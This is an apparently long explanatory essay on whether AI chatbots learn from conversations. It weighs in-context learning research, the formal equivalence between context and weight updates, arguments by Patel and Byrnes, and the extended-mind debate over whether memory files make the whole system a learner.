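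In another test directly relevant to memory between chats, they asked models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers were consistent. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke such rules in more than half of the scenarios in almost every comparison. When they asked the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30. A person who has learned something takes more or less one set of beliefs from one conversation to the next, whereas these models had a fairly coherent set only while their earlier answers were in the prompt.

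The theory's developers also object to this view. The Stanford post describes the model as "locating" a concept that it acquired in training, and puts "learned" in quotation marks when it refers to learning the concept from the prompt. One reason is an experiment by Min and colleagues (2022), who tested 12 models on 26 sets of questions and replaced the right answers in the examples with random ones. Accuracy barely fell. Ordinary training on random answers would have failed completely, so the examples must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing what kind of question to expect and what the possible answers were.

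Bayesians have a good reply to the general point, though not to every detail. An ideal Bayesian starts with every hypothesis it will ever consider, each with some probability, and evidence only moves probability among them. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. If finding the right hypothesis among those already available isn't learning, then an ideal Bayesian never learns, so that definition of learning seems too strict.

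Bayesian inference can describe both recognizing a known task and learning a new one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small networks on sequences from a fixed set of random sources. When the set was small, a network identified which source had produced a sequence and applied statistics stored in its weights. When the set was large, it estimated the statistics from the sequence itself, so it could handle sources it hadn't been trained on. The researchers traced a separate circuit for each method. Each method also matched a different ideal Bayesian predictor. The first predictor assumed that the source was in the training set, while the second assumed only that it was of the same general kind. We therefore can't tell from a good Bayesian fit whether a chatbot is recognizing a task or learning a new one.

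### Context as a change to the weights

If reading a prompt affected a model the way training does, it would matter much less that the weights are fixed. Researchers have looked for such a connection for years. These assistants run on networks called transformers, and the early claim was that transformers carry out gradient descent, the training procedure described in the opening section, on the examples in the prompt.

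A small case shows why this is plausible. Suppose the prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to predict $y$ for a new $x$ using a linear rule $w \cdot x$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, and so the prediction

$$w \cdot x = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x).$$

Attention, the part of a transformer that uses the keys and values of earlier tokens, computes sums of much the same form, with the $x_i$ as keys and the $y_i$ as values. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed that a simplified transformer can carry out this step exactly, and that simplified transformers trained on such problems end up doing something similar. Other researchers extended the claim to GPT models.

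More recent work suggests that gradient descent is one possibility among several. Dai and colleagues compared their 12 models with a range of known prediction methods, including some based on gradient descent, and no single method matched the models in every setting. They also proved that a transformer could in principle carry out three quite different families of method. Inside the models, they found different representations for different kinds of sequence. The study covered one type of task and its largest model had eight billion parameters, so the results don't rule out gradient descent elsewhere. But the general claim that models run gradient descent whenever they read examples now has little support.

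Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a claim that holds much more widely and doesn't depend on which method the model uses. In each block of a transformer, the attention layer passes its result to a small feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying that result by a matrix of weights $W$. For a given token, let $a$ be the attention layer's result without the context and $a_c$ its result with the context. The feed-forward network normally receives $W a_c$. It would receive the same thing without the context if we added to $W$ the matrix

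$$\Delta W = \frac{W (a_c - a)\, a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

The proof takes one line. Since $a^\top a = \lVert a \rVert^2$,

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a_c - a) = W a_c .$$

The change has rank one, meaning every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of a single row. It also has the smallest sum of squared entries of any change to $W$ that works.

For a check in two dimensions, take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a_c = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

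With the context, the feed-forward network receives $W a_c = (3, 7)$. The difference $a_c - a$ is $(2, 0)$, and $W$ turns that into $(2, 4)$. Since $\lVert a \rVert^2 = 2$,

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $a = (1,1)$ gives $(3, 7)$ again, this time without the context.

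The same construction works for a whole stack of blocks, with a further small correction in each. Dherin and colleagues tested it on a ten-layer transformer trained to predict numbers from example pairs. The normal run and the run with altered weights and no context agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the mathematics to the designs behind Gemma, Llama and other current models. The researchers asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then replaced the prompt with changes to the weights. At full numerical precision, the altered model chose the same token as the prompted model at every step. At the lower precision common in practice, it agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and on all of them once the researchers used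 a more stable version of the formula.

Dherin and colleagues also compared $\Delta W$ with the change produced by real training. They computed $\Delta W$ for a transformer given some example pairs, and separately fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the same pairs. The error on new cases fell in a similar way in both, and the two weight changes pointed in closely related directions. This is the best evidence that $\Delta W$ is related to learning. However, the network was trained specifically for such problems, and a chatbot reading complaints about a boiler notice has a less well-defined task.

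The main objection is that $\Delta W$ belongs to a single token. In the example, suppose another token gives $b = (1, 0)$ without the context and $b_c = (1, 1)$ with it. The right result is $W b_c = (1, 3)$, but the matrix we just worked out gives $(2, 4)$. This token needs a different $\Delta W$, and in general so does every later one. The computer doesn't store these matrices, or even compute them in normal use. They describe a calculation that would have given the same output. Deleting the context makes $a_c$ equal to $a$, so $\Delta W$ becomes zero. The identity is therefore no evidence that anything in the model has changed durably.

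The equivalence also proves less about learning than the fine-tuning comparison might suggest, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Such a network can't do anything useful with examples. When de Wynter tried one on several tasks, its accuracy was zero. Dherin and colleagues show that as the context grows, the successive changes to $\Delta W$ have the form of gradient descent, but they point out that any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise say that the equivalence doesn't show that the model runs a learning algorithm of this kind. It does show that the same output can be described as the result of a change in the weights or a change in the input.

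Dherin and colleagues partly avoid the dependence on single tokens by calculating the exact changes for up to 100 sample queries in a one-layer network and fitting one fixed matrix to all of them. With enough samples, the matrix worked nearly as well on queries outside the sample. If someone saved it into the model, the effect would outlast the text. But fitting and saving the matrix is a separate procedure that doesn't happen when a chatbot reads a prompt.

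A more interesting reply starts from the KV cache, which really does exist in the computer's memory. In the simplified form of attention used for the gradient-descent example, the context contributes

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q = M q,$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the keys and values of the earlier tokens and $q$ comes from the current one. The matrix $M$ depends only on the context. Each later token gets multiplied by it, just as it gets multiplied by the matrices that training produced. Someone who saw only the calculation for the next word would have trouble saying which numbers were weights and which came from the chat. Ordinary attention doesn't reduce to a single matrix, but the cached keys and values likewise affect every later word. By the fourth boiler draft, the model was working with stored numbers that the secretary's corrections had produced.

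*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) orders the parts of a model by how often each one updates. Attention adapts with every token, while the feed-forward weights stop changing when training ends. On this view, training is a kind of in-context learning with the entire training data as the context, and adaptation during a chat differs from it mainly in speed and in how long the result lasts.

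The secretary's only problem is how long the adaptation lasts. Behrouz and colleagues themselves compare today's models to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and can follow the present but forms no new long-term ones. The model used the cache from the boiler chat for the fourth draft. For the bicycle notice a week later, it computed a new cache from the summary and did not use the old one.

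## The view that it is only conditioning on the prompt

People who think the chatbot only conditions on its prompt start from the loss of the cache. Most of them accept that a model adapts during a chat, and some accept that the adaptation resembles a few steps of training, but they object that it never builds up. The network that reads the summary before writing the bicycle notice is the same one that opened the first boiler draft with pleasantries. The secretary could correct the network every week for ten years without making it any better at writing notices.

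### Practice and notes

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, came to this view by trying to use the models at work. In a June post (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel described spending probably more than a hundred hours on small tools to make automatic transcripts readable, choose clips to post online and help with essays. Patel rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks and found that impressive, but they stayed at 5, while Patel's human editors had become extremely good at the same sort of work by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

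Patel did see improvement within a session. When writing an essay with a model, Patel would give it an outline and ask for one passage at a time. The first few paragraphs were bad, so Patel rewrote one from scratch and showed it to the model. After that, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph could be good. But this feel for Patel's style was "lost by the end of the session", and the next essay began with bad paragraphs again.

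Patel uses an imagined saxophone lesson to argue that written notes can't replace learning by practice. A pupil tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the pupil away and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for a third. Patel thinks no child would ever learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, because playing depends on blowing, listening and adjusting. Yet users have no other way to teach a model. For the same reason, Patel expected summaries of long sessions to be brittle, at least outside programming, where most of what matters is already text. Even in programming, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary left out the reason for the change.

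The saxophone story fits some of Patel's tasks better than it fits the secretary's. The pupils in it are beginners, whereas a language model has already had an enormous amount of training. The model is more like a professional saxophonist who reads a note saying that this band plays its ballads slowly. The professional can follow that note, and the model can follow "short notices, date first, no pleasantries". Patel's editors had picked up something harder to write down, so the comparison with a beginner is fairer in their case.

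Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post. Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but thought Patel had overstated the difference between people and machines. People at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model using a score for each attempt, adjusts the model's weights in much the same way. In Greenblatt's view, models are worse at judging their own work and need more attempts to learn the same amount, but these are differences of degree. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies just hadn't made it easy to use. The two disagreed about how hard it would be to make a model learn from its user, but neither suggested that a note in the prompt was already enough.

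Patel's forecasts have since changed a lot. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued against the idea that businesses were slow to use AI only because new technology takes time to spread. Patel reasoned that if models were like human workers on a server, they could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up the skills of its other AI workers, so companies would adopt them very quickly. Patel concluded that the models still lacked necessary abilities, and expected human-level AI in the next decade or two.

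By November 2026 that had changed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. The new forecast was based on AI's progress on problems whose answers can be checked, and on what that progress implies for AI research. Patel mostly kept the earlier view. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still said that the models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. A model could be a superb researcher and still need a note about the secretary's preferences for notices. But Patel no longer believed that the lack of these learning abilities would hold everything else back for years.

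### A textbook in the prompt

Patel argues from experience with particular models. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that the limit comes from keeping a model's weights fixed, so longer context windows and better notes won't remove it.

Byrnes takes systems such as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself, as the standard for real learning. Such a system has one rule for choosing its next move and another for permanently changing its weights so that later moves are better. It can go from random play to expert play, and each thing it learns can support the next. When a reader asked whether an assistant that saves the user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up when needed was doing continual learning, Byrnes said it wasn't the real kind, but that people could call it whatever they liked. Byrnes's claim is about what such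 a system can do, and Byrnes thinks no set of notes could give a 15-year-old what twenty years in a profession would.

Suppose a company removed every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from its training text and trained a model on the rest. It then put linear algebra textbooks into the context window and asked the model to work with the subject. The model would have everything a student gets to read, but Byrnes expects it to fail. Byrnes predicts that models will "crash and burn" when a prompt is full of complicated, connected concepts that never appeared in training, and argues that a model needs nearly all the concepts in its weights to use them fluently.

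Why should reading not be enough? With its weights fixed, the model comes to the textbook as a newcomer each time it produces a word. It also has only a limited number of steps in which to make sense of what it reads. In a transformer, the result for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ depends on the results one layer below, for that token and the ones before it:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

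Results in the network move up one layer at a time and never down. A longer textbook in the prompt adds calculation within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of steps that can depend on one another stays proportional to the number of layers.

Mathematical concepts build on one another. A basis is a set of vectors with two properties, span and independence, each of which needs its own definition. Dimension is the size of a basis, and the rank of a matrix is the dimension of a certain space. If a network learned these concepts in training, it can recognise the word "rank" in its first few layers and use the rest for the problem. If the definitions are only in the prompt, it has to build them up in order. If it works out what a basis is by layer 20, only layers 21 and above can use the result, for this token or any later one. Dimension then has to come higher up and rank higher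 still, so with enough new concepts the model runs out of layers.

The KV cache doesn't remove this limit, because it keeps each result at the layer that produced it. It does make the comparison with a newcomer a little unfair, though, because the stored results for page 300 already reflect page 1, as far as the layers allowed.

### The dispute over written reasoning

Models can use many forward passes to reach an answer by writing out their reasoning, with each token they write fed back into the first layer. A network with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of up to about 60,000 layer-steps, each depending on the last.

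Complexity theory supports the reply. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, by Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, studies problems whose steps have to happen in order, so that adding parallel processors doesn't help. It argues that much of mathematical reasoning and decision-making is like this. A model that always answers in one forward pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle, and making the network wider doesn't change that. A model that writes more tokens for bigger problems may be able to solve problems outside this class. If Byrnes's argument were only about the number of layers, this would answer it.

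Byrnes says that replacing one forward pass with 10,000, with written reasoning, changes nothing. He says the reasoning only adds text for the model to read. The next forward pass has to read that text with the same weights and turn it back into concepts before it can use it.

This view is partly right. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the choice of one token carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the network's internal result for that token is a list of thousands of numbers. Only the token goes back into the network's first layer. But a few words can save a lot of work. A student who has proved a lemma and written it down can use it without proving it again. A model could likewise write down a recipe for finding the rank of a matrix (simplify its rows and count those that aren't all zeros) and later follow it without first working out what a dimension is. Human mathematics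 depends heavily on such shortcuts, but good textbooks are already full of them, and most people still can't use a textbook fluently after one reading.

The two sides disagree about whether a model's own notes can keep making new concepts easier to use, or whether the model loses track of the concepts as they accumulate. The theory shows that a model writing at length could carry out long calculations, but not that training produces a model that uses them to master a subject. Only experiments with unfamiliar material can settle the disagreement.

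Byrnes also applies the argument to imitation. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the moves of a game-playing program as that program improves from random play over a million steps. The developers then fix the transformer's weights and let it play on. Byrnes says the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves, though the original program might, because it would have to reproduce millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal results. This is a claim about real networks, since an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it. Byrnes accepts that a prompted model can imitate a few steps of training, and cites the same work by von Oswald and colleagues that supporters of the learning view rely on. A model could probably pass for someone who has spent a month on an introductory course, but Byrnes doubts that it could imitate someone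 spending years building a field that isn't in the training data.

A commenter called glazgogabgolab offered as a counterexample a study in which a network trained on another program's learning history seemed to keep learning with fixed weights. Byrnes asked whether the network had ever scored higher than it had seen its teacher score. If you watch a friend take an hour to beat a difficult opponent in a video game, you may be able to do it in five minutes, but only because you now know the trick. Glazgogabgolab first cited a graph as evidence that it had, then agreed that this was a misreading, because the network had probably also trained on later and better games than the graph showed. Glazgogabgolab still thought, with less confidence, that another of the study's results might stand.

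A different commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and found that it kept learning properly up to round 100. This fixed network therefore continued to learn past the length of its training examples. But the method only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, which is much simpler than learning linear algebra. The network was also recurrent, an older type that passes its internal state from one step to the next and so doesn't have the transformer's depth limit. Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with a large enough state could in principle imitate another learning program, but strongly doubts that anyone could train one to do so in practice.

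### Picking out a task the model already has

Models already do programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Another commenter pointed out that a person doing such a job has to learn along the way, for instance how an unfamiliar program works. Byrnes replied that this would be learning for a person but not for the model. Someone who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of nonstop reading, could do the job just by combining familiar things in new ways.

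This is the theory of task recognition applied to a whole day's work. It may well be true, but it makes Byrnes's position hard to test. Training data is so large that almost any success could be a new combination of old material, and outsiders can rarely check whether it is. AI's recent progress in mathematics, which helped change Patel's mind, raises the same problem. A new proof counts against Byrnes only if it needed concepts the model couldn't have built from what it already had.

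*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gives task recognition a mathematical basis. The paper assumes that the training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks and that the model has fitted this mixture well. It proves that, under some further conditions, a limited number of examples in a prompt is enough for the model to do one of these tasks nearly as well as possible. The analysis shows that in this setting the examples serve more to identify the task than to teach it.

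The odds calculation used earlier for the secretary's corrections shows why a few examples can be enough. Suppose the task is translating English into Finnish, and the odds against it, relative to a rival task, start at 10,000 to 1. If each example is 100 times as likely under this task as under the rival, four examples multiply the odds in its favour by $100^4$, or 100 million, which makes them 10,000 to 1. The number of examples needed depends on how easy the tasks are to tell apart, not on how hard they are to do. Four pairs of sentences can show that someone wants Finnish, but nobody could learn Finnish from them. The secretary's corrections can likewise select among styles the model already has, but they can't give it the ability to write a clear notice.

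The theorem supports the conditioning view less than it seems to. Wies, Levine and Shashua assume that the task is among those in the training text, so the prompt has little to do except identify it. Their result doesn't cover tasks absent from that text. They also use a version of Valiant's definition of learning, under which the model does learn the task, consistent with the paper's title. Gibson and colleagues' small networks, when trained on enough different sources, could handle new ones too. Recognition is probably the right account of the secretary's chats, but a prompt can produce more than recognition.

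If a prompt could only help a model recognize tasks from its training text, the model would do well only while new tasks resembled those. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed think that won't last. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any system that acts in it, so whatever the system has learned needs constant updating. They have a stake in the question, because they founded a company to build systems that keep learning from their own experience. Their argument also has less force for small matters such as this secretary's notices, where adding a line of text is enough.

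### The comparison with amnesia

Many people explain the conditioning view by comparing the model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, as Behrouz and colleagues do. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that these patients get by with diaries, whiteboards and notebooks, although they have learned nothing internally. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, compares Claude's stored notes about a user, which it can check, to the clues that the hero of the film *Memento* tattoos on his body.

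A good reply from a chatbot is weak evidence of memory, since a patient with amnesia and a well-kept notebook might convince a visitor for quite a while that he remembers.

But it doesn't support the claim that the model learns nothing. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the patients as able to learn within a session but unable to retain what they learned. In an online discussion involving the pseudonymous writer egg syntax, one participant asked why anyone calls it learning when the weights don't change. The answer was that the model learns and then forgets, much as people remember a six-digit confirmation code just long enough to type it in. Patel's complaint about lost preferences is consistent with that answer. Anyone who claims that the model didn't learn even during the chat needs Byrnes's argument or something like it.

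The comparison with amnesia is also inexact, because the model retains less than a patient in one way and much more in another. Amnesic patients can still acquire skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had Henry Molaison, the most famous of them, trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He got better at it over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. A model whose weights stay fixed would be no more practised after a thousand boiler notices. Within a single chat, however, a patient may forget what was being discussed after a distraction, while the model can still draw on the exact wording of a correction from a hundred pages earlier, even if it doesn't always use it well.

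The cause also differs, because Molaison lost the ability to form new memories through brain surgery, whereas companies choose to keep a model's weights fixed while it serves users. Transformer mentions one reason for this choice, which is that with enough updates even well-meaning users would probably make the model forget its original training. A patient also has one notebook, while the same network answers millions of people, each with a separate file. Those files affect what the assistant does so much that some people count them as part of the learner.

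## The view that the whole system learns although the model does not

On this view, the summary file is part of the learner, so the assistant learns even though the network does not. Before the boiler chats, the assistant consisted of the weights and an empty summary, $(\theta, s_0)$. Afterwards it consisted of the same weights and a new summary, $(\theta, s_1)$. The secretary's corrections caused this change, and the new pair writes better notices.

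A system can learn even if part of it never changes. The line-fitting program learns, although its code is fixed. In a chat product with memory, the fixed part is a huge network and the changing part may be only a page of text, but experience still alters the system.

On this view, deleting the summary removes part of the learner. The return of the pleasantries after deletion therefore does not show that nothing durable had happened, just as forgetting something after brain surgery does not show that a person never learned it. Whether this reply is fair depends on whether the summary belongs to the assistant as a memory belongs to a person, or only as a library book belongs to its reader. Philosophers have argued about a very similar question for almost thirty years.

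### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagined a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, whose memory is fine, hears about the exhibition, recalls the address and goes too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory.

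Clark and Chalmers reject the view that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. They argue that it adds a pointless step to every explanation of what he does, since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They think "belief" should cover what is in Otto's notebook, because this would group together cases that work alike, though they don't claim that people ordinarily use the word that way.

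They also describe a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin in but whose notebook wrongly gives the address as 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that his belief differs from Otto's. Such twins are only hypothetical among people, but chat products produce them all the time. The same network might serve the secretary, whose file mentions short notices, and a neighbour whose file mentions long and friendly ones. If both ask for a notice about bicycle storage, they will get different drafts because their files differ.

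### Does a summary meet the conditions?

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that make his notebook a good candidate for being part of his mind. They don't count everything a person has written down as part of the mind.

The first is that the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant. A chat-history summary meets this condition more fully, since the software puts it in the prompt whether or not it is relevant. Some chats, such as temporary ones, are exceptions, but Clark and Chalmers don't think Otto's beliefs disappear when he showers without his notebook. A store that the model has to search is a weaker case. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) tested agents (programs in which a language model works through a task step by step) that could save facts and look them up again. The agents saved up to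 17 items but searched the store only once per run and saw at most eight of them. In the basic version of the system, every fact they failed to recall was in the store, but that one search had missed it.

Second, Otto can easily get at the information. So can the model, because the summary is in its context window before it produces the first word of a reply. Khan and Lipizzi treat this condition as a matter of speed, arguing that a store can serve as an agent's working memory only if using it takes little time compared with a step of reasoning. By that standard, they classify Otto's notebook as long-term memory, because finding a page takes seconds. A summary already in the prompt needs no separate search.

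Third, Otto automatically trusts what he reads. Models mostly rely on the summary too, sometimes too much, as when the assistant recommended restaurants in Singapore to someone who had flown home. The model will probably set the stored preference aside if the secretary asks for a long, warm notice about the summer party, but Inga would also revise her belief about where the museum is if a friend told her it had moved. The condition therefore roughly holds, as long as "trust" means only that the model's output relies on the text.

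The fourth condition is that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason. The summary fits this condition poorly, because a background process wrote it, possibly using a different model, and nobody knows whether any of these systems is conscious. If a user imports a memory from another company's chatbot, that company's model wrote it. ChatGPT's older saved memories are closer to Otto's notes, because the model that was talking to the user wrote them during the chat. Clark and Chalmers had doubts about this condition themselves, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

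They could drop it because they were defining belief. For learning, how the information got there matters more. Suppose the secretary had never corrected a draft and had instead typed "short notices, date first" into the settings. The file and the bicycle notice would be the same, but the system wouldn't have learned the preference from the boiler drafts. If a hacker had added the line, most people would hesitate to call it learning. So the system view needs to require that the file changed because of what happened in the chats. A chat-history summary can meet this condition without anyone consciously accepting its contents.

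### Whose notebook is it?

Otto decides when to open his notebook, but the network has no such choice about reading the summary. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) discuss this difference in *ChatGPT, extended*, using a chatbot called Digital Andy. It combines an OpenAI model with a database of 58 publications by Clark, who helped invent Otto. For each question, a separate app finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. When asked "Who is Otto?" with only a standard instruction and no passages, the model remarked on the Germanic origins of the name. It identified him correctly once the passages were added.

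Smart and colleagues still conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system of Otto's kind, because the app looks up the text and the model only receives it. One could just as well call the model part of the app's extended system. A footnote explains that this is the lead author's view and that the three disagree about how much the point matters. They think a model that controls when searches happen would avoid the problem.

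By this standard, a summary is a poor candidate for the network's own memory because the software always inserts it, which is also why the summary did so well on constancy. But this objection hardly affects the claim that the whole product learns, since the product includes that software.

The file might also be part of someone else's mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant could hold some of a customer's beliefs about favourite meals. By the same reasoning, a file recording a secretary's preferences for notices could be part of the secretary's mind. The assistant could still have learned something, but the argument puts few limits on where we draw the boundary of a mind.

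### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, argue that connecting a tool to a thinker, however closely, doesn't make the tool part of the thinking. They mock the idea that it does with a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells make muscles contract, but they aren't part of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy.

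They say that showing a notebook is part of someone's mind requires an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition has to involve "non-derived" content, which doesn't depend on a convention. Nobody had to agree on what a pattern of brain activity means, as people did for a white flag to mean surrender. The line "prefers short notices" gets its meaning from the conventions of English, so the file on its own would not qualify as cognitive. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what counts as cognitive.

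In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replied that it isn't useful to ask whether a pencil on its own is cognitive. In Clark's view, the right connections make it a proper part of a larger cognitive system. Similarly, no single neuron in Inga's head knows the way to the museum. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, adds that nerves and muscles belong to one neuromuscular system, although neither is part of the other. According to Piredda, Adams and Aizawa have only restated the thesis they attack, that we should find the edges of a mind by looking at how things work together. Adams and Aizawa also don't require every part of a cognitive process to have non-derived content, so Otto's brain could supply it for Otto and the notebook together.

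That last reply is weaker when applied to a chatbot, because it is an open question whether anything inside the network has non-derived content. If nothing does, then on Adams and Aizawa's account the network does not think, with or without its file.

But the claim that the system learns does not depend on the claim about minds. For something to count as learning, Valiant required only a rule that works on new cases, and De Houwer and colleagues required only behaviour that changes because of experience. The summary is clearly part of the product, since the company built it in. Khan and Lipizzi accept that no measurement of speed or reliability could prove that a store is part of a mind, and claim only that it can do the job that engineers already call working memory. The dispute about minds therefore matters mainly to people who think that only minds can learn.

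### Notes instead of new weights

Engineers often count more than the model as part of the system, for practical reasons. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, runs its tools and keeps its records. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes recent advances in agents to moving work out of the model's internal computation and into lasting external structures, such as stored memories and written skills.

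A more ambitious version of this idea is that long context windows, good notes and frequent new models could replace weight updates for most work. Training a network on one user's day is difficult because a day provides little data and the training can damage what the network has already learned. In this version, the weights stay fixed, and the model writes short notes and longer documentation when it finishes a job. The notes go into every later prompt and might record, for example, that a certain company wants to communicate in German. The documentation stays on disk until a later instance of the model needs it.

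Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and each job needs 500,000 of them, which leaves 500,000 for notes. If the model does ten jobs a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the room lasts

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}.$$

By then the company has released a new model, which is given the notes and shortens them. With a longer context window too, it might have room for another 50 days of notes. These figures are invented and deliberately pessimistic, since 10,000 tokens a day is about 7,500 words of new notes. At 1,000 tokens a day, the same space would last 500 days.

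The second 50 days depend heavily on the longer window. If the new model cuts the notes by half, it starts with 250,000 tokens of them and would fill a window of the old size in 25 days. To last all 50, it needs a window 250,000 tokens larger, unless it moves some notes to disk. If the window never grew and each new model halved the notes, the system could keep going only by writing no more than 5,000 tokens a day.

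Writing such notes is hard. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh instance doesn't, and guess how that instance will respond to the note. Supporters of the idea suggest training models to do this with reinforcement learning. Instead of scoring a job as soon as the model finishes it, the trainers would have the model write notes $m$, give them to new instances, and score those instances on $n$ further jobs. The reward could be

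$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S_j(m) - \lambda\,|m|,$$

where $S_j(m)$ is the score on job $j$, $|m|$ is the length of the notes and $\lambda$ sets a small penalty for length. One suggested mix is 89% similar jobs, 10% unrelated ones and 1% exact repeats. The unrelated jobs are there to teach models to ignore notes that don't apply. This training would change the weights, but it would teach a general skill of keeping notes and nothing about this particular secretary.

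The scheme is only a sketch, and no experiment has tested it. The penalty for length could push models towards notes too dense for people to read easily. Users would then lose one of the main advantages of stored text, the ability to check and correct it.

Supporters concede that notes give a model information but don't make it more intelligent. A model that has answered a company's phones for a month may have excellent notes on its customers, but it reasons no better than on its first day, and better reasoning requires a new model. Supporters point out that adults are similar, since they keep acquiring knowledge while their ability to solve unfamiliar problems declines. But this comparison leaves out skill. Patel's editors became much better at their work without becoming more intelligent, and they gained more than a list of facts. If notes can't produce that kind of improvement, they will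 replace weight updates in fewer kinds of work than supporters hope.

### A lineage of models

If each new model reasons better and inherits the old notes, one could say that the learner is the whole succession of models. If the time between releases shrank from 50 days to an hour, the result would be hard to distinguish from a single system whose weights keep changing. Most people would think a system was learning continually if it stored each hour's events, trained a copy of itself on them and then switched to the copy, although it too would be a series of models. If people publish the notes online, a later model may also train on them, which could change its weights.

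The comparison works only if the new weights come from the old experience. In the hourly system, they come from the previous hour's work. In the proposal with notes, the next model reasons better because of the company's usual training, which may not have used the secretary's chats at all. The lineage keeps the secretary's preference because it keeps the file, and it becomes more intelligent for other reasons. Calling both of these learning makes it look as if the secretary had taught the lineage more than a preference.

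Chalmers, the other inventor of Otto, draws the boundary of a chatbot much more narrowly. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. If every chat is a separate thread, one entity received the secretary's corrections and another wrote the bicycle notice after reading a note. If the summary joins the two chats into one thread, the same entity received the corrections and later wrote the notice.

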